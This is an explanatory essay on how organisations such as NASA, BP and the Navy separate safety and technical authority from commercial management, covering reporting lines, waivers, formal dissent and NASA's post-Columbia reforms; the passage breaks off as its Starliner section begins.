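# Independent technical authority and safety reporting lines: how organisations separate safety judgment from commercial management

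## Why organisations separate safety judgment from commercial management

Under independent technical authority, engineers or safety staff decide whether a technical risk is acceptable, rather than the managers of a project or plant. These staff report to superiors who are not responsible for cost, schedule or revenue. NASA adopted a version after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The oil company BP had an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005 and set up its own version after the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010. Nuclear utilities, banks and shipping companies also have versions. AI developers face the same design problem because someone at each company has to judge whether a new model is safe enough to release.

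Commercial management means the managers responsible for cost, schedule, output or revenue, including programme managers at public agencies such as NASA. In many organisations, these managers also decide whether a worn part or a failed test justifies a delay. This creates a conflict, because their superiors judge them on delivery.

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, says staff are almost always under pressure to work faster and cheaper, often with bonuses attached, so they come to favour risk assessments that support the quick option. He says some technical people will see the danger, but they generally answer to fairly junior business managers, so their objections go no higher. He made these points to Trish Kerin in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, an interview for the anniversary of the 1974 explosion at an English chemical plant.

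An organisation can become unsafe without anyone being reckless. David Woods, a researcher on complex systems who advised the Columbia investigation, explains why in *How to design a safety organization* (2012). People under pressure to meet an immediate target give up work that serves slower goals such as safety. Each time, safety margins shrink a little, and each sign that they are shrinking has some innocent explanation. Woods calls it a paradox that "safety investments are most important when least affordable".

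### Reporting lines, advice and the right to stop

A reporting line is the chain of superiors who assign a person's work, judge it, and decide their pay and promotion. In line reporting, the superiors are the managers who run the business, so a refinery's safety engineer reports to the refinery manager, who reports to the head of refining. Functional reporting keeps the chain within the engineer's profession. The same engineer reports to a chief engineer, whose superiors are also engineers, up to the top of the company.

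Many companies have engineers report to two bosses, in what management writers call a matrix. The organisation chart shows a solid line to one boss and a dotted line to the other. *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?* (Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, 2020) argues that the two lines seldom stay equal. Usually only one boss picks the person for the post, sets their goals and writes their appraisal, so the dotted line becomes only a way to pass on information.

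The evidence comes from fieldwork at an oil and gas company in 2016 and 2017. Each operating unit's safety manager reported directly to the head of the unit, with a dotted line to corporate safety. In the same period the company reorganised its personnel department to report directly to head office, so it knew how to centralise a function when it wanted to. Because safety was left to the units, unit staff could "shop around" by asking another corporate expert if one advised against a plan.

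The decentralised arrangement let two production facilities respond differently to the same fault, the loss of the backup pump in a safety system. Staff at the first treated the loss as a change in risk, analysed it, and paid for a costly temporary supply. Staff at the second filled in the forms, concluded that nothing had changed, and ran for almost two months without the backup. No corporate safety specialist took part in that decision. The regulator noticed the difference during inspections and shut the second facility down until the company either repaired the pump or analysed the risk. The evidence comes from one company, which the researchers chose because its safety function was so decentralised, and Hopkins had argued the thesis for years before he co-wrote the paper. The case shows how the failure can happen, but not how often it happens or whether centralised companies do better.

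Organisations also choose what safety staff may do with their judgment, whoever holds the solid line. An adviser gives an opinion, which the manager may disregard. Staff with stop authority can halt or delay an activity until the safety concern is settled. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the Japanese utility TEPCO created a unit that monitored and advised its nuclear division and reported to the board. This is independent oversight, in which staff inside a company inspect the work of operating units and report outside those units' management. The Columbia investigators wanted NASA to have something stronger than oversight, an office that could make its own decisions.

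A widely used scheme sorts these roles into three lines. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, revised it in 2020 and explains it in *The Three Lines Model*. The first line is the operators, who deliver the product and manage its risks. The second is a risk function, whose specialists monitor and challenge the operators. The third is internal audit, which checks for the board whether risk controls, including the risk function, work as claimed. To do this, auditors must be accountable to the board, have unrestricted access to people and data, and be free from interference.

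The Institute of Internal Auditors counts the risk function as part of management, even where a chief risk officer reports directly to the board. It reasons that someone who sets limits and makes decisions cannot also give independent assurance that those decisions work. A safety office with stop authority is in the same position, so someone else has to check it.

### The manager's threshold and the reviewer's

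Some simple arithmetic gives a sense of how large the conflict can be. Suppose that going ahead today carries a probability p of an accident. Delay costs the manager's unit D, an accident costs the company L, and the manager bears a share s of that loss, through her budget, her bonus and her career. Going ahead costs her p × s × L on average, and waiting costs her D. She goes ahead whenever

p < D / (sL).

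The company bears the whole accident loss, L, so it should go ahead only when the probability of an accident, p, is below D/L, where D is the cost of delay. If D is $10 million, L is $5 billion and the manager's share of the loss, s, is 10%, the manager will proceed at any probability below 2%, but the company should proceed only below 0.2%. The table also includes a safety reviewer, who shares the blame for an accident but bears none of the cost of delay.

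| Accident probability | Company's expected loss | Manager's share of it | Manager's choice | Best for the company | Reviewer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $2.5m | $0.25m | Proceed | Proceed | Stop |
| 1% | $50m | $5m | Proceed | Delay | Stop |
| 3% | $150m | $15m | Delay | Delay | Stop |

The middle row illustrates the case for separation. The manager's choice is sensible on her own unit's accounts because it saves the unit $10 million, but it exposes the company to an average loss of $50 million.

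The calculation assumes that delay removes the risk entirely and costs the company the same amount, D, as it costs the unit. Either assumption could be wrong. If delay removed only half the risk, both thresholds would double and remain a factor of ten apart. If late delivery lost the company a customer and cost it $100 million in total, the company's threshold would rise to 2% and the manager would be right.

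Most of the gap comes from s, the manager's share of the loss from an accident. Ten per cent is a high estimate for a manager who may have changed jobs before an accident happens. Once her share falls below 0.2%, she gains by proceeding even when the accident is certain. Real managers have consciences and may fear prosecution, which in effect raises s. Laws that place safety duties on named people also raise it.

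The calculation also assumes that p is known, which it rarely is. A manager who estimates the probability at half its true value will proceed even when the true value is as high as 4%. An outside reviewer can therefore help in two ways, by giving a less biased estimate or by applying a stricter threshold, and a company may get one without the other. Neither accounts for harm that the company does not pay for, because L is only the company's loss. If the public would suffer another $5 billion in losses, the right threshold for the company and the public together is 0.1%.

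In the top row, the reviewer's threshold is zero because stopping costs her nothing. At a probability of 0.05%, she imposes a $10 million delay to avoid an average loss of $2.5 million. A reviewer who bears a fraction t of the cost of delay and a fraction u of the loss has a threshold of tD/(uL), which matches the company's only if t and u are equal. It is hard to imagine a pay scheme that achieves this. So if safety staff have a right to stop work, there also needs to be an appeal to somebody who answers for both the delay and the loss.

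Stopping work too often can harm safety as well as output. Woods describes safety offices with "cold water and an empty gun", which halt work by raising doubts but have little to offer when operators ask how to proceed more safely within their limits. After an accident, people listen to these offices anyway, but management sidelines them as the memory fades.

An approver can also change what managers propose. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, in *Financial Risk Management* (2009), model a trader who picks one of two assets and a risk manager who approves or refuses the purchase. A public signal indicates which asset is likely to pay off. The trader shares in gains but bears none of the losses, so she leans towards the riskier asset, which has the larger possible gain. Each purchase the risk manager approves uses capital that he could have given to another investment. If the trader expects him to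 refuse a bad choice, she has a reason to propose a good one.

In an illustrative example, with numbers not taken from the paper, the signal is right 80% of the time and the chance of approval is proportional to the risk manager's own expected reward.

- With no risk manager, the trader picks the risky asset against the signal once its bonus is more than four times as large as the other's.
- With a risk manager who earns the same from either asset if it succeeds, the safer choice is also four times as likely to win approval. It now takes a bonus sixteen times as large to tempt her.
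- If the risk manager too earns four times as much from the risky asset, he is equally likely to approve either, and the figure drops back to four.

In the last case the company still has a separate risk department on its chart but gets no benefit from it. Landier and colleagues show that independence becomes less effective as either person's pay depends more on large gains, and as the risky asset gets riskier. It can also fail if traders can offer risk managers lucrative jobs in return for lax supervision. These are theorems about a simplified model of a trading floor, supported by anecdotes from the 2008 crisis. The same reasoning applies to any approver whose career depends on the people who need the approval.

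### Five questions to ask of any design

Titles and charts reveal little about whether a safety function can do its job. Five questions reveal more.

1. Who appoints and pays the safety staff? Woods wants their leaders chosen outside the normal chain of command, and their money to come from somewhere other than headquarters, because he expects senior management to try to dominate them from time to time.
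2. What may they see? An office that lives on summary statistics learns of trouble late. Woods warns that a seat at the top table can itself leave safety staff cut off from daily operations.
3. What may they stop? The answer may be nothing, or a launch that has not happened yet, or a plant that is already running and earning.
4. By what requirement do they judge? A technical authority is a person or office outside commercial management that owns the technical requirements and decides whether a departure from them is acceptable. Recorded permission to proceed although a stated requirement is not met is a waiver. In the oil company that Monteiro and colleagues studied, senior engineers wrote the standards, and the managers of the operating units approved the exceptions.
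5. Who hears a disagreement? Escalation means taking an unresolved concern to the next higher level by a set route. Formal dissent goes further: it is a recorded disagreement that obliges a named superior to decide and to give reasons.

Woods says that a safety organisation must be independent, involved, informed and informative, but that meeting some of these demands makes the others harder to meet. Staff who work alongside the operators every day know what is going on, but they also come to share the operators' friends and deadlines, which makes it harder to stay independent. Keeping them at a distance protects their independence, but they then know less about the work.

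### Structure, culture and the case for the line

In *Organising for Safety* (2019), Hopkins argues that campaigns to win employees' hearts and minds seldom change a culture, because culture comes from the way the organisation is structured, including its reporting lines. By culture he means the way a group does things. His favourite example, in *The use and abuse of culture* (2018), is punctuality on the railways. Top managers received figures on late trains twice a day. Supervisors questioned late drivers sharply, and in extreme cases drivers could be fined or suspended for a day. Drivers came to care so much about punctuality that some drove too fast, and investigators listed that culture among the causes of a crash at Glenbrook in New South Wales.

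Hopkins told Kerin that the equivalent for plants that could explode is a separate engineering or process-risk function whose head reports to the chief executive. Its members work inside the business units, but senior specialists appraise them, and they receive no bonus for production, profit or cost reduction. Hopkins says that BP adopted this design after Deepwater Horizon and that process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases, improved significantly, though he is the design's leading advocate.

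The railway example does not quite support the remedy. It shows that close measurement, backed by penalties, changes what people do, but the supervisors who applied the pressure were the drivers' own bosses. The example could equally support making a company's ordinary managers care about safety as much as the railway's cared about lateness. Hopkins also grants that structures reflect the priorities of top leaders, which reflect pressure from regulators, markets and the public. If so, leaders who lose interest can dismantle the structure. The psychologist James Reason, in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), prefers a definition in which values and structures act on each other.

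The opposing view is that the managers who run an operation should be responsible for its safety. The IIA takes this position on risk in general, saying that specialists may help and challenge operators but that operators remain responsible for managing risk. This view is reasonable because operators know the equipment and control the budgets, and because a manager who can pass safety to another department may stop thinking about it. Woods lends it some support by citing Elinor Ostrom's research on fisheries and irrigation, which found that a single commanding authority tends to manage a shared resource badly and that several overlapping authorities can do better. He thinks safety margins may behave like such a resource, though he offers this as an analogy and has not tested it.

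The two views conflict less than they seem to, because responsibility for controlling a risk can be separated from the final decision on whether it is acceptable. The oil company in the fieldwork gave both to its business managers, and its corporate experts ended up as advisers. A company could instead hold managers fully responsible for running a safe plant but require them to get someone else's agreement before departing from a technical standard. The remaining dispute is whether managers who need that agreement keep looking for hazards themselves.

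## Control of requirements and waivers: NASA's technical authority

When the space shuttle Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam. Its main criticism of the structure was that one organisation, the Shuttle programme, controlled schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and waivers to those requirements.

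### Safety staff on the programme's budget

Each of NASA's field centres, such as Johnson in Houston and Kennedy in Florida, had safety staff, and headquarters had an Office of Safety and Mission Assurance. But the Shuttle programme decided how much safety support to buy from the centres, so the safety staff depended on funding from the managers they were supposed to check. One division chief at Johnson held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters. He advised the programme on safety and also ran a safety review for headquarters before each launch, so he was assessing his own work.

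Outside reviewers had been warning NASA about this since the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. The Rogers Commission, which investigated that accident, called for a safety office independent of the programmes, with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but left most of the safety money with the programmes and centres. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended central funding. NASA had not introduced it by the time of Columbia's final flight in 2003.

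Safety staff attended the meetings where engineers and managers discussed the foam strike but were largely silent. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed their silence to a lack of analysts and resources of their own. Without these, safety staff could only endorse the programme's analysis or argue against people who nearly always had more information.

### How foam became a maintenance problem

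The shuttle's requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the vehicle. Foam came off anyway, and the shuttles kept landing safely. Over 22 years, managers came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter, with damage to repair before the next flight. The main problem-tracking database included only strikes that someone had declared an "in-flight anomaly", so it understated how often foam hit the shuttle.

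Two shuttle flights before Columbia's last, foam broke off the bipod, the struts that joined the shuttle to its tank, and hit one of the booster rockets. At the readiness review for the next flight, managers repeated earlier assessments of foam loss and approved the launch. That flight went well, and nobody discussed the strike at Columbia's readiness review. After foam hit Columbia, the manager who chaired the mission's management team looked up the argument for continuing to fly after the earlier strike and called it "lousy" in an email.

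Engineers then asked for images of the wing, but programme managers refused. The engineers therefore had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the images that could have proved it. The Board thought that managers should instead have had to show that the shuttle was safe.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 4,222 components whose failure would destroy the shuttle and its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, about 77%, because it could not redesign or replace them. The high count does not in itself prove carelessness, since some parts, such as the wings, cannot have backups. But more than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without a review, which is harder to excuse.

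### Recommendation R7.5-1, duty by duty

The Board's main organisational remedy, recommendation R7.5-1, was an independent Technical Engineering Authority with eight duties. Most of these duties address specific faults the investigators had found.

| Duty | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|
| Develop and maintain technical standards for the whole Shuttle programme | The programme controlled its own requirements |
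| Be the only office that may grant waivers to those standards | Thousands of waivers, many with no recent review |
| Analyse trends and risks, from sub-systems up to the whole enterprise | Data sat in several databases that were hard to combine |
| Own the hazard reports and the analyses of how each part can fail | Many hazard reports relied on words such as "believed" |
| Analyse hazards across the whole vehicle | From 2001 the programme required Boeing to analyse only sub-systems |
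| Decide what is and is not an anomaly | Some losses of bipod foam never received that label |
| Verify launch readiness independently | The programme controlled both engineering and safety in the readiness review |
| Approve the terms for recertifying the shuttle | The Board wanted a recertification before any flights after 2010 |

Headquarters was to fund the authority directly, and the authority was to have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost.

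Control of waivers is the most obvious power on this list, but it might not have saved Columbia by itself. An office that only rules on waiver requests cannot act until it receives one, and managers who see foam as a maintenance matter have no reason to send one. The power to decide what counts as an anomaly applies earlier, and the authority could have used it to declare the earlier bipod strike an anomaly and demand an explanation before the next launch. It would also have needed the trend data to do that, so its analytical duties matter as much as its right to refuse waivers.

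Recommendation R7.5-2 dealt with the safety organisation, which checks that the programme has complied with the requirements. The Board wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct line authority over everyone working on Shuttle safety. At the time, the head of that office handled policy, advice, coordination and budgets but did not run the safety work.

NASA could fly again before completing these changes. In another recommendation, R9.1-1, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked for a detailed plan before the next flight, followed by annual progress reports to Congress. Major General John Barry, a Board member, explained later in 2003 that the changes would take years because they were meant to alter the culture.

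### The Navy and Air Force models

The Board took the idea from three organisations with strong safety records. One was Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy that is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion from research and design to disposal. The fleet operates the reactors within limits that a separate division of Naval Reactors sets. The director serves for at least eight years, and the office records the reasoning behind every technical requirement. Its leaders ask for minority opinions, and when nobody offers one, management has to examine the issue critically itself. By 2003 the Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident.

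SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme for preventing submarine flooding, began two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. A programme manager who wants to depart from a SUBSAFE requirement needs agreement from two separate bodies, one with final authority over technical requirements and one that verifies compliance. The Navy grants few waivers, and the programme is relatively well protected from budget pressure.

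The Aerospace Corporation is a federally funded research centre that checks rockets for the US Air Force. Its engineers follow each launch from design requirements to post-flight review, and send the Air Force a formal letter when they have verified that the vehicle is ready. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board credited this process with a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

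The numbers make these comparisons look like stronger evidence than they are. The Board picked organisations that had done well, so it could not tell how many others had separated technical authority and still had accidents. Naval Reactors also had long-serving leaders and intensive training, either of which might explain its record. Military and commercial rockets may differ in design and maturity as well as in who inspects them.

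At a 2003 hearing of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the federal agency that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons sites, board member John Mansfield said that NASA's unmanned rockets had an even better record than the Air Force's. He credited independent engineers, whom NASA's science centres had lent under pressure from the launch staff, and said the arrangement had to be hidden from budget-cutters. Unmanned rockets are simpler than the shuttle, so this comparison does not settle the matter either, but it shows that independent review was possible within NASA's own culture.

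### Warrant holders, and why NASA replaced them

NASA set up its first version of technical authority in 2004 and 2005. The Administrator, who heads the agency, delegated this authority to the Chief Engineer, who passed it on to named experts through warrants that belonged to them personally rather than to their posts. System warrant holders covered large pieces of hardware, such as the orbiter (the winged part of the shuttle) or its propulsion. Discipline warrant holders each covered a branch of engineering across the agency.

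Warrant holders set the technical requirements in their area, approved or refused waivers, and had a duty to look for alternatives. They did not report to programme managers, and an agency-wide fund paid for their time on warrant work. Their authority equalled a programme manager's only on questions of human safety, and disagreements went to headquarters. NASA described the arrangement as a virtual organisation because the warrants and the experts' networks of "trusted agents" spanned existing departments.

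Michael Griffin, who became Administrator in 2005, replaced it the following year. Technical authority would run through the directors of the field centres to their engineering departments, and to a chief engineer assigned to each project. Griffin kept the principle of separation, telling managers that a programme manager had no more right to change the technical requirements for safe operation than to change the budget set by Congress. Before a flight, the technical authority would certify that the requirements were good enough for safe operation, the programme manager would certify that the programme had met them, and the safety organisation would certify that the programme manager had complied.

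NASA made the change partly because its engineering departments already employed the people who understood the hardware, and making those departments responsible removed any doubt about whether the department or the warrant holder answered for the engineering. NASA also worried that its technical expertise had become too thin and wanted to rebuild it where the work was done. Griffin complained, too, that some staff at the centres believed they owned every requirement, including what a mission should achieve. He wanted those decisions left to the programmes.

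The change had drawbacks. Discipline warrant holders could refuse a waiver anywhere in the agency. NASA replaced them with Technical Fellows, senior specialists with executive-level pay who advise but do not exercise technical authority. The new arrangement also put the people who decided on waivers closer to the projects, because their departments supplied the projects' engineers. Warrant holders had been further removed from the programmes, though it is hard to say how far in practice after such a short trial.

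Another drawback was that ownership of requirements moved from individuals to departments. NASA seems to have seen the danger, because in its later guidance, *Waiver FAQs*, it insists that responsibility must rest with one identifiable person, since otherwise nobody is really responsible.

NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* presents the redesigned system as the agency's implementation of recommendation R7.5-1. The system does follow the recommendation's central idea, because someone outside the programme rules on technical exceptions. But the Board had asked for a single body, funded from headquarters, that also owned the hazard analysis and decided what counted as an anomaly. NASA spread the authority across its centres and defined it more narrowly.

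### The three authorities today

NASA (2020) sets out three technical authorities in its governance handbook. The text dates from a 2023 amendment, and its printed expiry date of January 2025 has passed.

- **Engineering** covers the technical requirements for designing and building the hardware and software.
- **Safety and mission assurance** covers fields such as system safety, reliability and quality.
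- **Health and medical** covers the health and performance of crews and other personnel.

All three technical authorities have funding that the programmes do not control. They give an independent view of technical risk, rule on waiver requests and handle dissent. The programme manager remains responsible for the safety and success of the programme.

Engineering authority passes from the Administrator to the associate administrator, then to the Chief Engineer, and from there to the centre directors and selected staff. Safety authority follows the same route, with the agency's safety chief in place of the Chief Engineer. Health authority goes to the Chief Health and Medical Officer, who delegates it to people at the centres. These lines can cross within a centre. At Ames Research Center in California, the chief medical officer holds health authority but reports to the director of safety and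 mission assurance, and so is independent of the projects but not of another technical authority.

In May 2026, NASA announced that its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, was also serving as Chief Engineer (NASA, 2026). Centre directors still report to him, while the mission directorates, which run the programmes, now report directly to the Administrator. In one respect this increases the separation between the centres and the programmes, because the Administrator is now their only common superior.

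It also gives one man two steps in the engineering chain, so an engineer overruled by the Chief Engineer can no longer appeal to a separate associate administrator. The handbook also makes the associate administrator the agency's chief operating officer, who reviews whether programmes are keeping to their plans. If Kshatriya keeps that duty, NASA's most senior engineer will also be responsible for delivering programmes. The astronaut Christina Koch will help him on the engineering side as acting deputy chief engineer from 1 November (NASA, 2026).

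### Formal dissent

Anyone on a NASA team who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or explicitly request a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on and their respective positions, reasons and recommendations, then present them jointly to the next level of management. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal, level by level, as far as the Administrator. Under the handbook, a manager who rejects a dissent while an appeal is pending must explain why to the dissenter and the managers above.

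Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, told engineers at NASA's Goddard centre that engineering, safety and medical authorities are responsible for seeing dissents through the process. NASA had conceded in an earlier training document, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, that dissenting views had sometimes failed to reach decision makers at the right level. This happened with Columbia, when engineers sent one another worried emails about the wing that never reached the managers running the mission.

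NASA requires a dissent to have a clear and sound rationale, and rules out "vague or unyielding opposition". The Columbia engineers could have met this standard even though they lacked the images to prove that the wing was broken. They could have dissented from the refusal to take those images, on the ground that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything their damage model was designed for.

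### A part that fails its test

An example waiver shows how the three arrangements differ. Suppose a spacecraft bracket must have a safety factor of 1.4, meaning it must withstand 1.4 times the largest load engineers expect in flight. They expect 100 kilonewtons, so the bracket must hold 140. In the test it breaks at 130, a factor of 1.3. A redesign would take four months, and the programme asks for a waiver.

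The request has some basis, because the bracket held 30% more than the expected load. But the factor of 1.4 is there to cover errors in the load forecast and differences between brackets. The real load could be 20% above the forecast, or 120 kilonewtons, and the bracket that flies could be 10% weaker than the one tested. If the test bracket had broken at 140 kilonewtons, the flight bracket would still hold at least 126 and survive. Because it broke at 130, the flight bracket might hold only 117 and fail.

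The programme might be able to avoid a waiver by launching only in light winds. If that reduced the expected load to 90 kilonewtons, the safety factor would be 130/90, or about 1.44, and the bracket would meet the requirement. Some launches would have to wait for better weather.

Before 2003, the Shuttle programme manager decided whether to grant the waiver. Engineers would present the test result, and programme-funded safety staff could object. But the manager, who was also responsible for the launch date, could accept the factor of 1.3 without asking anyone to study the light-wind option. The waiver would then join thousands of others and might not be reviewed again for ten years.

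Under the 2004 design, the request would go to the warrant holder for that part of the spacecraft, who would consult the warrant holder for structures. Their job included looking for alternatives, so they would probably find the light-wind option. The programme manager could not overrule them and approve the waiver, but could take the dispute to headquarters.

Today the organisation that set the requirement must approve the exception, unless it has delegated that decision. A centre can therefore decide a request about its own standard, while a request about an agency-wide standard may go to headquarters. The project's chief engineer at the centre would normally handle the request and, under the guidance in NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, make sure that the answer reflects the view of the centre's engineers. If the engineering and safety authorities disagree, they must settle it between themselves before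 giving the programme a binding answer. The programme must also agree to the waiver, and managers one level up hear of the request in time to overrule the decision. An engineer who thinks that 117 kilonewtons is too little can file a formal dissent.

The same bracket could fly at 1.3 under any of the three arrangements. Since 2004, though, the programme has had to persuade someone who is not responsible for the launch date. The current version adds more people who can object, but makes it less clear who decided.

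### Does an outside office weaken the line?

At the 2003 hearing, A. J. Eggenberger, vice chairman of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, raised the main objection with Barry. He believed that a project needs its own strong engineering organisation and that safety is the responsibility of the line, meaning the managers and engineers who do the work. If an office "off to the side" had to approve every waiver, the project might pass its difficult questions to that office and neglect its own engineering. Eggenberger also pointed out that every dispute eventually reaches someone at the top, who is not really in charge unless they can say yes or no.

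Barry replied that a programme manager would still be responsible for daily operations, most of which need no waiver, and could not hand that over. He added that separation would force people to do the technical work properly. The investigators had found NASA deciding on waivers and specifications using slide presentations instead of full engineering analysis. Barry thought a more detailed study of the bipod foam might have revealed how serious the problem was.

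This answers only part of the worry, because managers who remain responsible on paper may still do less engineering. Whether they do probably depends on how the outside office handles poor requests. If its engineers fill in the missing analysis, the project team learns that it can leave that work to the office. If they send the request back, the team has to do the analysis before launch and, like the trader who faced a risk manager, has a reason to do it well the first time.

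Eggenberger's point about the top of the organisation is correct, and R7.5-1 does not conflict with it, because the Administrator can still decide between the programme and the technical authority. Under the old arrangement, a dispute could end inside the programme without the Administrator ever hearing of it. A separate authority can bring the engineers' case to the Administrator alongside the programme's, but it cannot protect the decision if the Administrator is under the same pressure to launch.

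Mansfield, who sat on the same board as Eggenberger, was more sympathetic to the separate office. He said that fleet commanders sometimes cannot have their submarines where and when they want them because the engineers insist on a repair, but the commanders still run the fleet.

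## How NASA's technical authority has worked in practice

In June 2006, NASA's Chief Engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, advised against launching the space shuttle Discovery. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and decided to fly. The disagreement was an early and very public test of the technical authority NASA had set up outside its programmes after losing Columbia.

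### Two objections to a launch

The mission, STS-121, was the second since the Columbia accident. On the first, in July 2005, a large piece of insulating foam had again broken off the fuel tank, though this time it missed the shuttle. NASA removed the long foam ramps that the piece had come from. The agency kept dozens of smaller ramps, which stop ice from forming on brackets along the tank but could also shed foam. Scolese and O'Connor wanted NASA to redesign these smaller ramps before the next flight.

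Both men recorded a "no-go" at the readiness review but did not pursue their objections further. They explained that the foam threatened the shuttle more than the crew, because astronauts in a damaged shuttle could shelter on the International Space Station until another shuttle collected them. Griffin accepted the risk of losing the vehicle. NASA planned to retire the shuttle in 2010 and still had to finish building the station, and he thought a long delay would crowd the remaining flights together and add to schedule pressure.

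Whether this counts as a success depends on what a technical authority is for. The engineers who worried about Columbia's wing never got their case to the mission's managers, whereas Scolese and O'Connor put theirs to the Administrator, who defended his decision in public. But they could not overrule him, and any appeal within NASA would have gone back to him.

Their reason for dropping the matter was also weaker than it looks, because a rescue shuttle would have needed a tank with the same kind of foam ramps, and NASA would have had to launch it in a hurry. The case shows that the authority could get a hearing from NASA's top managers, but not what would have happened if the authority's own leaders had thought the crew was likely to die.

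Discovery and every later shuttle landed safely, but this is weak evidence that the new arrangements worked. *Analysis of NASA’s Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident* (Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer, 2006) gives Challenger's last mission as the shuttle's 25th and Columbia's as its 113th, so NASA flew 87 missions in between without losing a shuttle, under the safety organisation that the Columbia investigators later condemned.

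After Columbia, the shuttle flew 22 more missions without a loss. There had been two losses in the first 113 flights, a rate of about 1.8%. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been (111/113)²², or about 68%. NASA would have needed 168 consecutive safe flights to bring the chance below 5%. Even then, it would have been impossible to tell from the flight record how much the technical authority had contributed and how much was due to the redesigned tank or the new inspections in orbit.

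### A forecast of declining influence

In *Risk Analysis of NASA Independent Technical Authority* (2005), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues examined how the original warrant-holder system might fail. They first mapped who directed whom and what information came back, from Congress down to the programmes and their contractors. They then asked how people might fail to carry out the responsibilities on the map.

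The authority could approve something unsafe, refuse something safe and so lose support, take too long to decide, or make a good decision that never affected the hardware. The team identified about 250 risks in all.

They also built a computer model to see how the authority might change over time. Its nine parts covered factors such as the launch rate, safety staffing, the ageing of the shuttle and how successful the programme seemed to managers. The parts affected one another, so a change in staffing could alter the number of incidents, which would later alter how much managers spent on safety.

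Leveson and colleagues ran the model 200 times with different assumptions about the authority. In more than three-quarters of the runs, it gained influence early and kept risk down for a long time. Its influence then slowly faded, largely because it had succeeded. With few accidents, managers came to see safety as a solved problem and moved money and attention elsewhere. In the other runs, the authority quickly lost the influence it had gained, waivers piled up, and serious incidents became frequent.

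These proportions depend on equations and ranges that the modellers chose, so they are not the odds that NASA faced. The mechanism is more useful, since it is close to Woods's description of how people stop listening to safety offices as memories of an accident fade. In the model, the number of outstanding waivers rose sharply only once risk was already climbing, so a manager who watched that number would notice the trouble late.

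A programme can also keep its waiver count low by calling its exceptions something else. Seven members of the group that checked NASA's preparations for the July 2005 flight saw this happen (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005, *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*). Critics had often said the Shuttle programme had too many waivers. When a design review of the fuel tank found numerous open items, the tank project announced that it would list them in a "Verification Limitations Document" and so would not need waivers.

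Crippen and colleagues also describe a review in February 2005 at which a senior programme manager said that items did not need certification to fly and that the programme could even get waivers for the safety certification. Nobody at the table contradicted him, although he was not the most senior person there.

In another case, Ralph Roe of the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, an independent technical group within the agency, formally asked the programme to pause so that his engineers could evaluate its new risk models. The programme had more than 20 of them, and several fed into one another, so an error in one could carry through to the rest. The programme ignored him, though his centre and others later did limited reviews.

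The seven members acknowledged real improvements to the shuttle and praised much of the workforce. They saw the warrant system when it was only just starting, so their account is not a fair test of how it would have worked once established.

### The review of 2017 and 2018

In February 2017, NASA began an internal review of whether it was still meeting the intent of the Columbia report. The review team looked at how the three technical authorities worked and how NASA funded them, compared them with practice elsewhere, and consulted the programmes as the authorities' "customers". The team put five proposals to two of the agency's senior councils, which met jointly in April 2018. NASA's memo *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records the decisions.

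| Subject | Original proposal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and scope | Narrow the scope of formal technical authority | Keep both as they were |
| Independent funding | Keep the existing model | Keep it, but look for gaps and excesses |
| Roles | Standardise them | Clarify them and update the documents |
| Passing on experience | Combine personal teaching with an annual day of remembrance | Accepted |
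| Dissent | Set guidelines for when a disagreement becomes a formal dissent | Publicise the existing route, and shorten it where appropriate |

The review in the first row was set up to check whether NASA was living up to the Columbia report, but it produced a proposal to shrink the main reform that followed that report. NASA dropped the idea after considering comments from its centres, mission directorates and headquarters offices. Those comments may reflect support for the authorities, including from the programmes they constrain, or just a reluctance to reorganise.

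The memo lists decisions but includes no findings and no direct answer to the original question of whether NASA met the intent of the Columbia report. The follow-up work does point to some weaknesses. NASA asked its chief financial officer to define the minimum independent funding every authority should have and to identify gaps, including any in health and medical authority. It also wanted to settle what part the director of Johnson Space Center should play in accepting risks to a crew.

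NASA put the heads of the three authorities in charge of the changes to their own functions, and their plan was due that September. One of them was Ralph Roe, whose request the Shuttle programme had ignored in 2005, before he became Chief Engineer.

### Starliner: the decision to bring it home empty

The arrangement was tested again in June 2024, on the first flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule with astronauts. Helium leaked and five thrusters stopped working as the capsule approached the space station. The two astronauts flew it manually within 250 metres of the station while the flight team recovered four of the thrusters, and then docked safely.

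The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) is the best early account of what followed. Congress set up this panel of outside experts after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967. Its members watched NASA's deliberations closely and attended flight readiness reviews.

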